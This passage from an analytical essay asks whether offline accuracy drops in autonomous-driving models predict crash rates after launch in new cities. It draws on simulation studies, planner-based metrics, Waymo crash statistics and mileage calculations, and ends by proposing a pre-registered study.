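The two companies' studies had different results for closed-loop driving. In Waymo's simulations, failures fell steadily as training grew. A failure was a collision, or much more or much less progress than the human driver had made. In NVIDIA's simulations, the distance driven before leaving the road levelled off at about 1 km beyond 256 hours of training data. NVIDIA's test had only two highway scenarios, and its planner was trained on real camera images but tested on simulated ones. Waymo's models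 receive tracks and maps, so they don't face that mismatch.

Both companies used private recordings, so outside researchers can't regroup the results by city. A company's announcement that its cars now drive in a new city is weaker evidence that varied training helps. The company may have mapped the streets and retrained its models on local recordings first, and without a zero-shot score, readers can't tell how well the earlier model would have done there.

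## Whether an offline accuracy drop predicts crashes in a new city

A company that plans to launch in a new city wants to know whether its cars will crash more often there. Tests on recorded data show how much accuracy a model loses in the new city. Getting from that loss to a higher crash rate takes an argument with four premises:

1. The tested model resembles the one that will drive the cars.
2. Lower average accuracy means more errors at moments that matter.
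3. Those errors change how the car drives.
4. Worse driving causes more crashes.

Each of the four premises is plausible, but the conclusion depends on all of them. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

### Research models and deployed systems

Companies' driving systems, like research models, learn from recorded driving, and researchers have found that detectors, forecasters and planners of many designs lose accuracy on data unlike their training data. Where models' accuracy on shifted data is linearly related to their accuracy on familiar data, a company's stronger model should beat a research model in both cities but still lose accuracy in the new one.

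However, the two kinds of system differ greatly. The AutoBot forecaster that did poorly in Singapore was a small model trained on 10,000 samples from Boston, whereas Waymo's scaling study used 447,000 hours of driving from several cities. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also describes several types of sensor as indispensable. If unfamiliar shop signs confuse a camera model, lidar can still measure the shape of objects in front of the signs.

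Companies also change their models before launch, so the zero-shot gap may be mostly closed by then. Wang and colleagues' NOMAD paper describes the current practice as collecting human driving in the target city and fine-tuning on it, one city at a time. It adds that the self-driving company Wayve has shown zero-shot transfer with large pretrained models, but only to cities similar enough to the training data. Cities with distinctly different traffic still need local recordings.

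Local recordings are unlikely to close the gap completely, because they miss rare situations. Suppose flooding or a street festival blocks the road about once every 5,000 miles, and the developer records 2,000 miles in the city. The chance that the recordings contain no such event is $e^{-0.4}$, or 67%. In situations missing from the recordings, the car still depends on what it learned elsewhere.

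A published transfer gap is therefore better evidence about the risk of launching without local preparation than about the crash rate after a normal launch. A company can avoid this problem by running the zero-shot test on its own system, but outside researchers usually can't.

### Errors at the moments that matter

Standard detection scores treat a missed car in a distant parking lot much like a missed car braking just ahead. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) instead measures how much a detector's errors would change a plan. Its neural planner was trained on nuScenes to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds, given a map and the objects detected in the past two seconds. For each time step, the planner outputs the probability that the car will be in each 0.3 m square on the ground.

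Their score, PKL, compares the planner's output when it receives the true objects $o^*$ with its output when it receives the detector's objects $\hat o$:

$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^*)\,\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \hat o)\big)$$

A perfect detector scores zero. In a simplified example, the planner gives a 90% probability to driving on and 10% to stopping. If a false detection just ahead reverses these probabilities, the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or 1.76. If the false detection is 30 m behind the car and the plan doesn't change, the divergence is zero. Average precision would penalize the two mistakes about equally.

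When Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene, the nuScenes benchmark's own detection score hardly depended on which five they chose. The PKL score was worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast. They then picked 75 scenes in which the two scores ranked two sets of errors in opposite order, and asked online workers which set was more dangerous. PKL's ranking matched 79% of the 730 responses. Some workers misunderstood the task, and an opinion about a two-second clip is weak evidence about crashes.

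Average accuracy still carries some information about dangerous errors. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) compared three detectors on nuScenes, and mean AP and PKL ranked them in the same order. But the two scores diverged at intersections, at high speed, in dense traffic, in rain and at night. The MEGVII detector's mean AP was 0.49 whether the recording car was stationary or moving slowly, but its PKL rose from 0.13 when stationary to 1.24 when moving slowly. Traffic density and the number of intersections vary between cities, so two cities with the same drop in AP could differ a lot in how many of the errors are dangerous.

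Whether an accuracy drop predicts crashes also depends on the type of error. The 56-point gap on Waymo's data between detectors trained on KITTI and those trained on Waymo came mostly from badly sized boxes rather than missed cars, so it may overstate the danger.

Planner-based scores can also miss serious perception errors, as *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) found with PKL. In one of the paper's examples, noisy detections made the planner brake very suddenly, changing the car's jerk (the rate at which its acceleration changes) from −0.72 to −76.4 m/s³.

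### Offline error and simulated driving

Researchers have tested whether prediction errors lead to bad driving by training many models, scoring them on recordings and then letting them drive in simulation. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) did this with 45 camera-based models in the CARLA driving simulator. The models differed in training data, network depth and training method. They controlled only the steering, and each test consisted of 25 trips to a destination.

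The offline score was the average squared difference between the model's steering and an expert driver's. Among the better half of the models, its correlation with the share of trips completed was only 0.39. Two models had similar offline errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A single large error in a turn can cause a crash but hardly changes an average over hours of driving.

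The correlation rose to 0.77 when the test data also included images from two cameras angled to the sides and recordings of the expert recovering from random steering errors. These images include views from off the expert's path, which the model will encounter when it drives.

#### A seen and an unseen town

Codevilla and colleagues trained all the models in CARLA's Town 1 and tested them in both Town 1 and Town 2, so theirs is the closest of these studies to a cross-city test. The table shows five of the models.

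| Model | Error, Town 1 | Error, Town 2 | Trips completed, Town 1 | Trips completed, Town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One camera, no steering noise | 0.0007 | 0.0066 | 84% | 4% |
| Balanced training data | 0.0011 | 0.0066 | 92% | 56% |
| Trained on absolute error | 0.0012 | 0.0061 | 96% | 52% |
| No regularization | 0.0014 | 0.0092 | 92% | 8% |
| Standard network, 25 hours of data | 0.0007 | 0.0166 | 76% | 4% |

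The study lists 15 models this way. Every one of them had a higher error and completed fewer trips in Town 2, so a drop in offline accuracy did go with worse driving.

The size of the accuracy drop poorly predicted how much worse a model drove. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between the increase in error and the fall in completed trips was only 0.1. It rises to 0.5 without the two models trained on an hour of data or less, which completed so few trips in Town 1 that their number could not fall much.

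Error in Town 2 was more useful for choosing a model, and its rank correlation with trips completed there was −0.78. As with transfer gaps, comparing models on the same target data is more reliable than comparing one model's scores in two places. It is still far from perfect, since the first two models in the table had the same error in Town 2, but the first completed one of its 25 trips and the second completed 14. The weather also changed between the two tests, so some of the drop is unrelated to the town.

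#### Forecasts that change the traffic

A forecast can also change what happens next, and a recording can't include that reaction. If a car's forecaster predicts that another driver will pull out, the car slows down, and the other driver may then pull out because the car slowed.

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight forecasters with two planners in a simulator with reactive traffic, using 50 scenarios for each forecaster. The driving score averaged safety, speed and comfort. With RVO, a simple planner, the forecasters' average error on recorded data had essentially no correlation with the driving score. With DESPOT, a more sophisticated planner, forecasters with larger errors tended to lead to higher driving scores, though this could be due to chance.

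Forecasting error tracked driving performance much more closely when Tran and colleagues measured it during the simulated drives instead of on recordings. Their figures imply correlations of about −0.77 for RVO and −0.51 for DESPOT, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with better driving. They attribute 77.0% of the original mismatch for RVO and 70.3% for DESPOT to the fact that road users in recordings can't react to the car.

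The forecaster's speed also mattered. When the planner had to work in real time, assuming that every vehicle keeps its current speed gave a driving score of 0.753, while LaneGCN, a neural forecaster that takes 24 times as long to run, scored 0.637. With 30 times as much time to plan, the constant-speed assumption scored 0.761 and LaneGCN scored 0.742. An adaptation method that lowers a forecaster's error in a new city could therefore make the car drive worse if it slows the forecaster down.

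#### Newer studies

In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the steering study with 82 models on 36 longer routes in CARLA. They scored driving by distance completed, with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The two offline measures that had done well in 2018 did worse. To improve on these measures, they gave more weight to errors in situations where the model was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by running each model several times with random parts of the network switched off and checking how much its outputs varied.

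This measure needs only a recorded human drive, without labels for other vehicles, so a developer could use it soon after reaching a new city. Aich and colleagues also tested it on small remote-controlled vehicles. It did best in short tests with traffic lights and crossing objects, but on longer outdoor routes an ordinary average error correlated better with the driving score.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The next table gives the absolute value of each correlation. The Bosch figures from Wang and colleagues are rank correlations.

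| Study | Offline measure | Driving measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | Squared steering error | Trips completed | 0.39 |
| Codevilla and colleagues | Steering judged as left, straight or right | Trips completed | 0.65 |
| Aich and colleagues | Steering judged as left, straight or right | Driving score | 0.22 |
| Aich and colleagues | Steering error relative to the size of the turn | Driving score | 0.56 |
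| Aich and colleagues | Uncertainty-weighted error | Driving score | 0.69 |
| Wang and colleagues (Bosch) | Distance from the human path | Driving score | 0.14 |
| Wang and colleagues (Bosch) | NAVSIM score | Driving score | 0.90 |
| Wang and colleagues (Bosch) | Collision part of the NAVSIM score | Driving score | 0.45 |

The value of 0.14 follows from the study's table of seven planners. Its text gives 0.36, but neither figure is statistically significant.

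The 0.90 for NAVSIM is encouraging, but it comes from eight planners whose quality varied widely. Two of the top three swap places between the benchmarks. SafeDrive had the best collision score but fell from third on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. None of the planners entered a new city between the tests, and NAVSIM's test streets largely overlap with its training streets.

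Other recent work also favors measures closer to driving. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) scores forecasts by their accuracy or by the variety of futures they cover, depending on how critical the situation is. The resulting scores tracked driving performance better than ordinary forecast error did. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls NAVSIM-style scores proxy evidence and recommends combining a test on real recordings with a closed-loop test in reactive traffic.

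Offline error may be more useful for comparing versions of a single design. Wang and colleagues at Bosch point out that in Waymo's scaling study, offline loss and simulated failures fell together within one family of models, but that this relation does not hold across different designs. The weak agreement between test modes in nuPlan is another reason not to rely on one offline score.

### Driverless crash records by city

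Worse driving should lead to more crashes if everything else stays the same. If one in a hundred dangerous encounters ends in a crash, doubling the number of encounters doubles the number of crashes. But a cautious car can make up for poor forecasts by slowing down, and other drivers can brake to avoid it. A lower simulated driving score also need not mean more collisions, because these scores measure more than safety. In Bench2Drive, hitting a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.60, and driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.70.

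Crash records measure the outcome directly. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Waymo with human drivers in the same four cities from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

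If crashes occur independently, the 95% interval for the crash rate, based on 64 crashes, is 0.99 to 1.63 per million miles, or 60% to 76% below the human rate. The table shows the results by city next to Waymo's driverless mileage through June 2026. The IIHS comparison didn't include Atlanta.

| City | Crash rate compared with human drivers, 2021–2024 | Driverless miles through June 2026 (millions) |
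|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 92.1 |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 67.1 |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 82.4 (Bay Area) |
| Austin | 4% higher | 21.1 |
| Atlanta | | 8.6 |

The figures for individual cities are much less certain than the total. If half of the 64 crashes happened in San Francisco, the 95% interval for that city would run from 8% to 56% below the human rate.

Austin's interval must be wider still. EVMagz reports that Waymo had driven only 3.22 million driverless miles there by June 2025, six months after the IIHS data ends. At roughly the human crash rate, that distance would produce about 13 crashes, and Waymo's cars had probably had far fewer by the end of 2024. With 13 crashes, the interval would run from 45% below the human rate to 78% above it. With three, it would run from 79% below the human rate to about three times that rate. Austin's result therefore doesn't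 show that Waymo's cars had trouble adapting to the city.

In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. If the human benchmark is exact, random variation in the crash count gives a range of 79% to 84% for the reduction. Waymo also reports 95% fewer serious injury crashes.

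The benchmark is a larger source of uncertainty. According to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026), about half of all crashes and a third of injuries are missing from police records. IIHS therefore had to judge which of Waymo's crashes the police would have recorded. Eric Teoh, the study's lead author, said that current data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

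These low crash rates are strong evidence that Waymo's way of launching in cities works, but they don't measure zero-shot transfer, because Waymo chose the cities and could prepare its system for each one. A city where the system did badly in testing might never appear in the records, because the company could delay the launch. All five areas are also in the United States, so the records contain no evidence about driving on the left. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) describes early groundwork in more than 20 further cities, including Tokyo and London, where traffic keeps to the left.

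They also don't contradict the research on transfer gaps. A planner trained without Austin data could lose half its accuracy there and still drive safely in the city after retraining on local data.

### How many miles a new city needs

The crash rate in a new city is unknown at launch, and even a perfect record proves little at first. If the true rate is $\lambda$ crashes per mile, the chance of driving $m$ miles without a crash is $e^{-\lambda m}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

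$$e^{-\lambda m} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{m} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

With no crashes in 100,000 miles, the crash rate could still be as high as 30 per million miles. Showing that it is below one per million takes about three million miles without a crash.

Even a good fleet would probably fail that test. At Waymo's overall rate of 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, a fleet would average 3.8 crashes in three million miles and have a 2% chance of having none. A more realistic goal is to show a rate below the human rate of 4.06. The next table gives the mileage needed for different numbers of crashes.

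| Crashes so far | Miles needed (millions) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 4.2 |

A large fleet can cover these distances quickly. Waymo had driven 10.7 million driverless miles in Austin by December 2025, 7.5 million more than it had by June. At that pace, it drives three million miles in less than two and a half months.

The rates of the most serious crashes take much longer to measure. If human drivers have a type of crash once in 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without one to show that it does better. That is more than Waymo had driven in all its cities combined by June 2026. A company therefore can't tell from its early crash record in one city whether its cars are less likely than human drivers to kill someone there.

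### Using offline tests before launch

Before this mileage exists, developers can use offline tests to find problems, but not to estimate a crash rate. A large drop in accuracy is a good reason to delay a launch and investigate, but a small drop is a weaker reason to go ahead, because a few dangerous errors can leave the average almost unchanged.

A list of failures is often more useful than a score. A developer could run the unadapted model on local recordings and sort its errors by how much they change the planned path. If most of the worst cases involve minibuses stopping for passengers, the team knows what to label and simulate. After retraining the model, the team can replay the same cases in closed loop to see whether the car now handles them correctly.

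Recordings can also help a team choose between candidate models, if it tests them all on the same target streets and none of them trained there. Supervised driving then shows how the chosen model performs when its own actions affect the traffic. A safety driver can step in before a mistake becomes a crash, and these interventions happen far more often than crashes, so they provide evidence sooner.

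### A direct test of the link

No study has yet measured a system's transfer gap in several cities before launch and compared it with the crash rates afterwards. A company with many launches ahead could do so as follows:

1. Freeze a copy of the driving system before it receives any data from the new cities.
2. Record the same mix of roads, traffic and weather in every city, and hold out some streets for testing.
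3. Measure the frozen copy's transfer gap on those streets, using both average accuracy and a score that reflects changes in the plan. The reference is the same system retrained on other local streets.
4. Measure the gap that remains in the version the company actually launches.
5. Publish these scores and the planned analysis before driverless service begins.
6. Have an independent group count crashes and miles in each city and estimate the local human crash rate.

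For city $c$, let $m_c$ be the miles driven, $b_c$ the human crash rate and $g_c$ the transfer gap measured before launch. A simple model of the expected number of crashes is

$$\text{E}[\text{crashes}_c] = m_c\, b_c\, e^{\alpha + \beta g_c}$$

Including the human rate accounts for the fact that some cities are more dangerous for everyone. If $\beta$ is clearly above zero, cities with larger gaps have more crashes than expected from their traffic. If $\beta$ is close to zero for the frozen copy's gap but positive for the gap that remains after local preparation, that preparation removes most of the risk that the zero-shot test detects.

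Some of the data needed to test whether an offline accuracy drop predicts crashes is public. Waymo's (2025) release notes for its safety data list downloadable files with miles by location, individual crashes and human benchmarks, but no offline scores for the deployed system.

With few cities, such a study could detect only a strong correlation between gap and crash rate. The correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant with five cities, but only 0.40 with 25. Researchers could also split the cities into a small-gap group and a large-gap group and drive equally far in both. At Waymo's average crash rate, they would need about 38 million miles in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a crash rate twice as high in the large-gap group. To detect a rate only 20% higher, they would need about 680 million miles, even if the cities were otherwise alike.

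Companies would also tend to launch only where the remaining gap is small, which would make any link harder to detect. The study should therefore include cities where a company tested its cars but postponed the launch. Researchers could count interventions by safety drivers in those cities. They could also run the frozen copy on the car's computer without letting it steer, then simulate what would have happened when it disagreed with the driver. This would show how the unadapted system fails without exposing the public to it.
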